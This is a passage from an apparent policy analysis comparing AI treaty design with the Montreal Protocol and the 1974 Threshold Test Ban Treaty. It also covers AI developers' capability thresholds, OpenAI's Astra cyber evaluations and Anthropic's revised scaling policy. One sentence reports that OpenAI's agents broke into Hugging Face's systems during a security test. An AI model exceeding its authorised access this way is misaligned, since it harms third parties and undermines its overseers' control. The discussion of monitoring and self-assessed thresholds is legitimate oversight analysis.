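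Producers had another reason to make more HCFC-22. Its production creates a by-product, HFC-23, and factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits for destroying it under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism. An analysis published by Carbon Market Watch (2010) found that some plants may have raised their output for the credits, despite caps on how much counted. Plants in the scheme made about a third of the world's HCFC-22. The growth in production is therefore consistent with baseline inflation but doesn't prove it.

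The evidence is more direct for HFCs. Most developing countries' baselines depend on their output or consumption in 2020 to 2022. According to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), some refrigerant producers hurried to build HFC plants before those years to compete for larger quotas afterwards.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat reports that developing countries' HFC production and consumption peaked in 2022 and then fell, well before they had to, and calls this "a significant achievement". It may be, but 2022 was also the last baseline year for most of these countries, and a producer that had inflated its baseline would have had less reason to keep output high after that. For the remaining group, ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia, the baseline years are 2024 to 2026. If output there also peaks in 2026, goodwill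 will be a less convincing explanation for the early declines.

An AI treaty would create the same incentive if it limited each state to a share of the computing power it had on a future date. A single limit for everyone, such as 10^25 FLOP, avoids baseline inflation, although developers may still have other reasons to rush before the limit applies.

### CFC-11 and the detection of secret production

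Each party reports its own production, imports and exports to the secretariat every year. If a factory makes CFCs illegally, the national figures probably won't include them, but scientists may find them in the air.

By 2010, the treaty required CFC production to have ended in developing countries as well, apart from exempted uses. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in Nature that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, so its presence in the air did not prove that anyone was making more. But its concentration had been falling steadily and then began to fall only about half as fast, and Montzka and his colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making it again.

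A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

Scientists detected the violation without sending in inspectors or getting help from whoever was responsible, but about six years passed between the start of the increase and the first publication. Locating the source also depended on having monitoring stations downwind of it, which many parts of the world lack. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a similar puzzle today, a mismatch between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and estimates from atmospheric measurements.

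An AI treaty would have no check as independent as atmospheric monitoring. Countries can sample the air for a gas released elsewhere, but a training run leaves nothing similar to sample. Electricity use and chip purchases may reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could keep tightening its limits partly because companies had substitutes for the restricted chemicals. A manufacturer could give up CFCs and go on making refrigerators. The substitutes were imperfect. HCFCs still damage the ozone layer, and HFCs are greenhouse gases whose consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year in 2016, mostly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. But the substitutes were good enough that the parties could ban one substance and deal with its successor later.

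AI capability has no such easy substitute. Someone who wants help designing drugs might be content with a narrow system that can do little else, but a company or army that wants the most capable general system wants exactly what the treaty would restrict. This difference seems to weaken the comparison with the Montreal Protocol more than any other.

The small number of producers is a closer parallel to AI. A few chemical companies, of which DuPont was the largest, made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could regulate factories instead of millions of refrigerators. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. But CFCs had to be produced continually because refrigerators leaked and wore out, while anyone with a trained model's weights can copy it at almost no cost. Even a late limit on CFCs therefore reduced future damage, whereas a limit on training that takes effect after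 a dangerous model exists leaves that model in use unless the treaty also controls copies.

Concentration also undermines the voting rule. The Montreal parties could outvote a reluctant industrialised country because there were dozens of others. Suppose an AI treaty adopted the double majority, with states that have leading AI developers in one group and all other states in the second. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Weighting votes by computing power, as the 1987 text weighted them by consumption, would give a veto to any state with more than half of the total.

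Trade measures penalized countries that stayed out. The 1987 text required each party to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The London Amendment added a ban on exports to non-parties from 1993. A country outside the treaty could then not trade these substances with members unless a meeting of the parties found that it was following the rules anyway. The amendment also treats a state as a non-party for any substance whose limits it hasn't accepted, which gives states a reason to ratify later amendments.

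For AI, parties could refuse to sell advanced chips or cloud computing to non-parties. This would put pressure on states that depend on imports, but much less on the United States, whose companies design many of those chips. China could respond by building more of its own. Trade measures might therefore bring other states into a treaty that the United States and China had already joined, but they are unlikely to persuade either of these two AI leaders to join.

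The Multilateral Fund, set up by the London Amendment, also helped by paying developing countries' agreed extra costs. These countries' duties are in effect conditional on funding. If one notifies the secretariat that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived, the other parties may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the matter. According to allAfrica, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier. KT Press reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency's main estimates of the need had started at $1.23 billion.

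### One adjustment cycle and AI's rate of progress

An adjustment takes two years if the panels take their full year, followed by six months' notice and then six months' delay before the decision binds. The parties can shorten this by circulating a proposal while the panels are still working, or by choosing an earlier date for the decision to bind, but they can't shorten the six months' notice. In practice, the parties have been slower. *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a consolidated text that runs to 2018, lists seven meetings that adopted adjustments. The closest two were 21 months apart, and the last two were 11 years apart.

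One common measure of AI capability, the length of task that a system can complete, has recently doubled about every four months, by the 2026 estimates of Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. If that rate continued, capability on this measure would grow as follows while the parties worked through the Montreal procedure:

| Stage | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
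| Notice of a proposal | 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Notice, then the delay before the decision binds | 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| Expert panels, notice and delay in turn | 24 months | 6 | 64 times |
| Longest gap allowed between assessments | 48 months | 12 | 4,096 times |

If the trend continues and experts begin work when AI systems can complete one-hour tasks, the limit they recommend would start to apply when systems can complete 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days of work. The trend may well slow down, and a system that can handle tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could partly make up for a late decision with a steeper cut, as they did in Copenhagen. The parties to an AI treaty might not be able to correct a late decision if the delay let someone build a system that people could no longer control.

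Drafters could keep the binding adjustment but reverse its default, as the 1987 text did for the 50% CFC cut. A compute threshold would then fall every few months on a fixed schedule unless a large majority voted to stop it, so delay would no longer keep the looser limit in place. Drafters could also let a technical body make small changes between meetings. Under either option, governments would have to give up more control than they did in Montreal, over a technology they would probably find much harder to replace than CFCs.

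## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: judging whether a limit was crossed

A limit is only useful if the parties can tell when somebody has crossed it. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT or about 11 Hiroshima bombs. The limit never changed, but the two governments argued for much of the 1980s about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it.

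Each party to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had to measure indirectly something that the other side controlled, and then decide whether the result was above or below a limit. Parties to a conditional AI agreement would face the same task, although the treaty itself was not conditional, because its limit did not depend on a trigger.

### A limit observed before ratification

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. According to Timerbaev's *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the two delegations were instructed to leave the threshold blank in the text so that the leaders could set it at their summit. The final choice of threshold was therefore political, even if seismologists advised on it.

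The limit was a real restriction, because both countries had tested much larger weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. It was meant to restrain the development of new ones, as the American negotiator C. Paul Robinson later testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

Ratification took 16 years. The US government first waited for a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Its paper *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* says the 1974 treaty would have been incomplete without one. The two countries signed the companion treaty in May 1976, and that year each announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit pending ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the US Senate did not consent to ratification then or when President Reagan resubmitted the treaties in 1987, and they entered into force only in December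 1990.

The delay in ratifying the treaty made the limit harder to check. Under the original protocol, each side would give the other geological data about its test areas and the yields of two explosions in each geologically distinct area. These data would have helped the Americans measure Soviet tests, but the Soviet Union did not have to supply them until both sides had ratified. The Senate held back partly because it doubted that the Americans could measure Soviet tests well enough. Even after ratification, the Americans would have had no independent way to check the yields the Soviet Union supplied.

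### From seismic waves to kilotons

American analysts relied mainly on seismometers outside the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by a research office of the US Congress, explains the method. Analysts measured the first waves to arrive through the Earth's interior, called P waves. They took the largest amplitude in the first few seconds, *A*, in billionths of a metre, and divided it by the duration of one wave cycle, *T*, in seconds. The body-wave magnitude, written m_b, is then

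m_b = log(*A*/*T*) + a correction for distance.

The logarithm is to base 10, so an increase of one unit means the waves are ten times as large. Analysts averaged the results from many stations and converted the average into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield.

Nearly all of those explosions were American tests in Nevada or French tests in the Sahara. The Soviet Union had announced yields for only a few of its own tests. Without a further correction, the formula therefore treated every Soviet test as if it had taken place in Nevada.

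The Nevada site lies above unusually hot rock, some of it perhaps partly molten, which absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. A bomb exploded at Semipalatinsk therefore produces a larger signal at a distant seismometer than the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published formula for each site, with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

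- Semipalatinsk: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*
- Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Suppose seismometers record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.08. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a log *Y* of (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about 2.17, which is a yield of about 149 kilotons, just within the limit. The Nevada formula gives a log *Y* of (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67, which is a yield of about 464 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

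Nobody in the American government was making quite so crude a mistake. Analysts subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes before they applied the formula, and the dispute was largely about how much to subtract. Here is the same reading of 6.08, converted with the Nevada formula after different corrections:

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 464 kilotons |
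| 0.2 | 263 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 198 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 172 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 149 kilotons |

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated the difference between the sites at about 0.3 to 0.4 units, based on other seismic waves, which travel near the surface and mostly avoid the hot rock. Even within that narrow range, the test's estimated yield could be almost a third over the limit or just under it.

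Scientific panels repeatedly advised the government to subtract a larger correction, and it did so several times in a decade. The constants in the official formula were secret, so outside scientists could dispute the government's estimates but not reproduce them.

### The charge of "likely violation"

In March 1987, President Reagan reported to Congress that "a number of tests constitute a likely violation" of Soviet obligations under the treaty. No outside body had the job of deciding such questions, so each government judged the other's compliance.

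Two arguments supported the charge. The first was that several Soviet tests had much higher seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but the difference in geology would produce this gap even if the Soviet Union was complying. The second was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly after the treaty's first two years. If the Soviet Union had been testing right up to the limit in those years, the larger tests that followed must have exceeded it.

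But the early tests may have been well below the limit. The same pattern of testing had appeared in Kazakhstan in the two years before the treaty. The seismologists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes, and others, suggested that the Soviet Union had moved its largest tests there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. In 1987 the Soviet Union also offered to let American scientists measure explosions at its test site. This would have been a strange offer from a government that had been cheating, because better calibration would improve estimates of its past tests as well as its future ones.

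The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. By the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit. Unless both countries were cheating at a similar rate, measurement error was the more likely explanation.

Sykes and colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Their estimates from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged about 153. Adding surface waves, where available, lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to about 150. This is good evidence against large violations, though the two methods were not fully independent because they had chosen a correction of 0.35 to make the P waves agree with the surface waves.

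Some readings above the limit are inevitable if a country tests close to it. Officials described American estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning the true yield would lie between half and double the estimate 95% of the time. If the Soviet Union had conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there would have been a 92% chance that at least one would measure 225 or more. A single high reading therefore proved little, and the whole distribution of readings was more informative. Twelve days before Reagan sent his report to Congress, Milo Nordyke of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory testified that the distribution was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

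Robert Barker, a Defense Department official, warned senators of the opposite danger, that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. Three such tests in a row had about 1 chance in 64,000 of all measuring that low.

That calculation holds only for random errors, which differ from one test to the next. A wrong bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction. Subtracting too little would lead the Americans to accuse a country that was complying, while subtracting too much would let the Soviet Union, if it knew, exceed the limit repeatedly without detection. Caution alone could not settle which way to err, so the scientists who wanted a larger correction had to show that it was accurate.

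The standard of adequate verification changed too. In 1974, American officials considered a factor of two good enough, but by 1988 they were asking for a factor of 1.3. Many people believed the officials chose this figure because it matched the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, an on-site method that the Reagan administration favoured.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, the two countries carried out a Joint Verification Experiment. Each set off a nuclear explosion at its own site and let the other measure it there.

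The Americans measured yield with a method called CORRTEX. Before an explosion, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave expands, it crushes and short-circuits the cable. The technicians measure how fast the intact part of the cable shortens to calculate the speed of the shock wave, and from that the yield. The method doesn't depend on how well distant rock carries seismic waves, but it needs precise surveying. A one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the explosion can change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

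Seismologists also estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion of 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P waves and surface waves, using formulas they had worked out beforehand, and got 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, got 118 kilotons from recordings at four stations within 750 kilometres.

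Priestley and colleagues used a Nevada formula for waves that travel through the Earth's crust and mostly avoid the hot rock below. The Nevada formula for P waves would have given a much higher yield. By the two published formulas above, a 113-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 5.99, which would indicate about 360 kilotons in Nevada.

One calibrated explosion was not enough to relate seismic magnitude to yield across the whole Semipalatinsk site. Ringdal (1989) checked seismic estimates against the yields Soviet scientists had published for some earlier tests. After adjusting for yield, he found that two explosions in different parts of the site's Shagan River area differed by 0.13 magnitude units. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, that difference can change a yield estimate by about 50%.

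Still, access helped a great deal. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) that by September 1990, on-site measurements and better analysis had lowered American estimates of the yields of both past and current Soviet tests. The committee ruled out any major violation but could not tell whether the Soviet Union had complied fully or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times. It doubted that slight violations would have had any military purpose.

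In June 1990 the two countries signed new verification protocols, which kept the 150-kiloton limit and added two lower thresholds for inspection. Each side could inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the explosion with equipment such as CORRTEX and with seismometers inside the other country.

The lower inspection levels made serious cheating much harder. To test a 300-kiloton weapon secretly, a country would have to muffle the explosion until it looked like about 35 kilotons instead of 150, or inspectors would come. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that the underground cavity for this would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the other side might still discover it. The committee admitted that the inspection levels would be harder to monitor than the main limit. This was acceptable because a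 40-kiloton test that escaped inspection would still be legal.

The committee also worried that Soviet inspectors would use their access to spy on American weapons programmes, and complained that nobody had fully assessed the risks at the Nevada site. It objected that a joint commission could change the verification rules without the Senate's consent. The senators were reluctant to accept even changes in inspection procedures, whereas governments in the Montreal Protocol had accepted changes to the limits themselves without new ratification.

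### One or two slight breaches a year

The negotiators foresaw that a test might exceed the limit by accident, because a bomb's designers can't predict its yield exactly. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet side raised the example of a device with a modeled yield of 145 kilotons that turned out to be more powerful. The two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation", according to the understanding quoted by FAS. Such breaches would still be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations.

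A hypothetical example shows how such a tolerance affects behaviour near a limit. Suppose actual yields vary around the designers' prediction with a standard deviation of 10%. A device designed for 145 kilotons would then exceed the 150-kiloton limit more than one time in three. If every accident counted as a violation, a cautious government might aim for 125 kilotons, which would reduce the chance of exceeding the limit to about one in 44. If two accidents a year were allowed, a government that ran ten such tests in a year could aim for about 138 kilotons.

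The tolerance therefore lets a country that intends to comply test closer to the limit. It also protects the treaty from collapsing over an accidental breach. But a country could pass off one or two deliberate breaches a year as accidents, because yield estimates don't show whether a breach was intended. The understanding also didn't define "slight".

A larger gap was that the understanding covered a tester's errors in predicting a bomb's yield but not an observer's errors in measuring it, which were the subject of most of the dispute in the 1980s. The two governments had agreed what to do if a test's actual yield accidentally reached 155 kilotons, but they had not agreed how far an estimate had to exceed 150 before it counted as evidence of a violation.

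The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a standard for judging violations by analogy with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police don't ticket a driver whose radar reading is 58.7, which corresponds to 160 kilotons, but they do above 65. By that standard, a violation would become likely at an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons. The Soviet Union still couldn't safely test at 185 kilotons, because an overestimate could make such a test look much larger than 200 kilotons. To limit the harm from a small breach, the study also advised against setting a limit just below a yield at which particularly important tests become possible.

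### Lessons for a capability threshold

A training run can produce a more capable model than its developer predicted, much as a nuclear device designed to yield 145 kilotons can yield 155. Testers can also misjudge a model even when they follow their own rules correctly. The parties to an AI treaty would need to agree on a margin for both kinds of error before any of them had a result to defend.

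This tolerance would have to work differently for AI, though, because a model that slightly exceeds a threshold still exists afterward, whereas an explosion is over at once. A treaty that excused accidental breaches would also need to specify what happens to the model, for instance by requiring the developer to store it securely and not use it until the parties had consulted.

Calibration would be difficult, as it was in the Cold War, because accurate measurement requires access that could expose secrets. The most accurate way to measure a yield was to analyse the radioactive products of the explosion, which gave an error of about 10%. But this required access to the test site, and perhaps information that would reveal the weapon's design, so the Americans did not routinely use it on Soviet tests. States might likewise have to accept less accurate tests of AI models to keep the models' inner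 workings secret.

Without some access, biased measurements could again look like cheating or conceal it. If American testers developed their methods on American models, and those methods brought out less of what a Chinese model can do, the testers would underestimate the Chinese model. The Nevada formula produced the opposite error. To find the bias, each side could test the same set of reference models and compare results. The Office of Technology Assessment described a nuclear equivalent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange devices of known yield.

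AI models have no equivalent of a "known yield". A nuclear test happens at a particular moment, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record it without the tester's cooperation. It also releases a definite amount of energy, so better instruments and more data could bring the American and Soviet estimates together. A model gives off no comparable signal, and it has no single capability to measure because its performance varies with its tools and instructions. The parties to an AI treaty may therefore have to define the threshold by a particular testing procedure and accept its result as decisive.

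## AI developers' own capability thresholds and what happened when they were reached

Several AI developers have adopted policies that set capability thresholds for their own models, and in 2026 some models reached them. The policies are voluntary, and each company decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold. This makes them a poor substitute for a treaty, but they are the only capability triggers for AI that have been tried so far.

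### If-then commitments as company policy

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, had worked on the idea since 2023. He hoped that companies would learn by trial and error how to test for dangerous capabilities and guard against them, so that governments could later adopt methods companies had already used. He also thought the commitments would help companies plan. Anthropic, for example, reported that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to be ready for the next level in its policy.

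The early policies differed in what a company would do if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing as needed until its protections caught up. Google DeepMind would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests. The second option let the company keep training after reaching a warning level unprepared, as long as it monitored the model more closely.

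### Coordinated pausing

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a dangerous finding at one developer should stop the others as well. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer pauses certain research and development.
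3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching specified safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers would pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they would sign an agreement to pause. In the third, a single auditor would test the models of all participating developers, who would all stop if any model failed. In the fourth, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

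Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its model fails a test, and fixing the problem takes four months. If it pauses alone, it ends up a month behind. If both pause, it keeps its three-month lead. Coordination therefore gives the leader less reason to hide a bad result, but the rival gives up a chance to overtake. The rival also needs to know which of its own projects count as "related", and explaining this could reveal what the leading model can do and roughly how its developer achieved it.

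Competing companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, whereas governments that made the same agreement by treaty could change the law. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that one of its models might have reached the highest level in its framework, the framework did not require any other developer to pause.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of the 2023 version, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't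 plan to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human guidance. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal and no human guidance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened (well-protected) targets from start to finish. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for a Critical model.

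OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can ask for deeper study and reaches a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a score above the pass mark doesn't by itself mean the model has reached the threshold. The group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions. Outside experts may advise but have no vote.

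GPT-6 Astra was the first model to go through the whole process. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI then published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), followed by *Path to Astra* (2026), which gave the determination.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls |
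| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, with its strongest cyber functions restricted |

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes the tests. One public benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running web code, and scores how far it gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the result was inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. So the company built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data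 ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, using up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, though the experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also took over the operating system within 12 hours.

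Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

So two competent testers gave different answers to something close to the question in OpenAI's definition. They may have disagreed because they put in different amounts of effort, since a shorter test could easily miss an attack that takes 64 agents more than a day, or because they meant different things by "hardened". One browser and one operating system also may not count as "many" systems. OpenAI took the cautious reading, which was probably right given what Astra had done unaided, but a government that wanted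 to keep its own model below a treaty threshold could have cited Irregular's results to argue the opposite.

### Whether the promised halt followed

OpenAI halted some of its work but never all development of Astra. From 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls and allowed the rest to continue. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning began because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier cybersecurity test. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

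OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its framework, which requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI had set stricter requirements before it restarted the large run. The condition is looser than the one in the 2023 framework, which required safeguards to lower the model's score before development could continue. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached Critical, OpenAI was still promising a revision.

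For 25 days, OpenAI could not rule out Critical. It used that time to build safeguards, restarted its largest run, announced the determination four days later and released the model two days after that. This sequence matters to treaty drafters because a trigger of "cannot rule out" would have halted all development of Astra from 7 August. Because the trigger was a positive finding, OpenAI could choose what to stop. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it did so. A rival government would still want to know how long a developer can remain uncertain and who decides when that period ends.

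OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing required roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the work. In OpenAI's tests of the safeguards used at release, requests for working demonstrations of an attack succeeded 2.4% of the time for ordinary users and 92% of the time for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

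### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment before Anthropic had to carry it out. Karnofsky, who wrote the if-then primer, led the rewriting.

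No capability test prompted the change. Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund report a second argument, that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have forced it to adopt very costly protections or even pause. This argument applies to any treaty with a capability trigger. The harsher the consequence, the more a developer gains from finding its evidence inconclusive. A treaty could address this by giving the decision to another body, but that body would still depend on the developer for access,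 which the developer would be just as reluctant to provide.

The old pledge had always allowed exceptions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI has a similar clause, but to use it, the company must publicly acknowledge doing so, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

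Until 2026, Anthropic started with strong protections and could lower them if other developers did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two companies would each be happy to use strong protections as long as the other did. Under the old rule, both would start with strong protections and neither would have a reason to change. The same two companies would start with weaker protections under the new rule, and again neither would have a reason to change. One attraction of a treaty is that both could strengthen their protections on the same day.

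Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". It still assesses most of its own work, since outside review of the reports was compulsory only in narrow circumstances. In a later version, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request such a review.

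The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund started out critical and became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they regretted losing the prospect of an actual pause, which would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because a published report is unlikely to do the same.

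Companies can revise their policies quickly enough to keep up with the technology. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four new versions since February, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol have always left at least 21 months between adjustments. Anthropic can move this fast because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement, but that also means others can't rely on the policy staying the same.

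### One weapons threshold reached and a higher one not

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, cause damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

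In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic itself decided to treat the lower threshold as reached and the higher one as not reached. The protections it had promised for the lower threshold were already in place. They include filters on dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around those filters, and security against theft of the model's weights.

The decision on the higher threshold was closer. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether it reached the threshold then depended largely on how much damage they could do, and no experiment can safely show whether a weapon would be far worse than COVID-19. Under version 3.0, finding that the model had reached the threshold would have required Anthropic to apply its existing level of protection to a wider range of uses and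 to advise policymakers. Anthropic thinks this threshold calls for much stronger security, but that is only a recommendation to the whole industry. If Williams and Freund are right about incentives, the milder requirements should have made it easier for Anthropic to find that the threshold had been reached, so its finding that it had not is somewhat more believable than it would have been under the old policy.

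OpenAI reached a similar pair of conclusions about Astra's biological capabilities and published more of its reasoning. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level, although two of these may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High. Astra failed all four tests of biological prediction that OpenAI used for the Critical level.

| What the model had to predict | Mark for concern | Astra's best score |
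|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package genetic material | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

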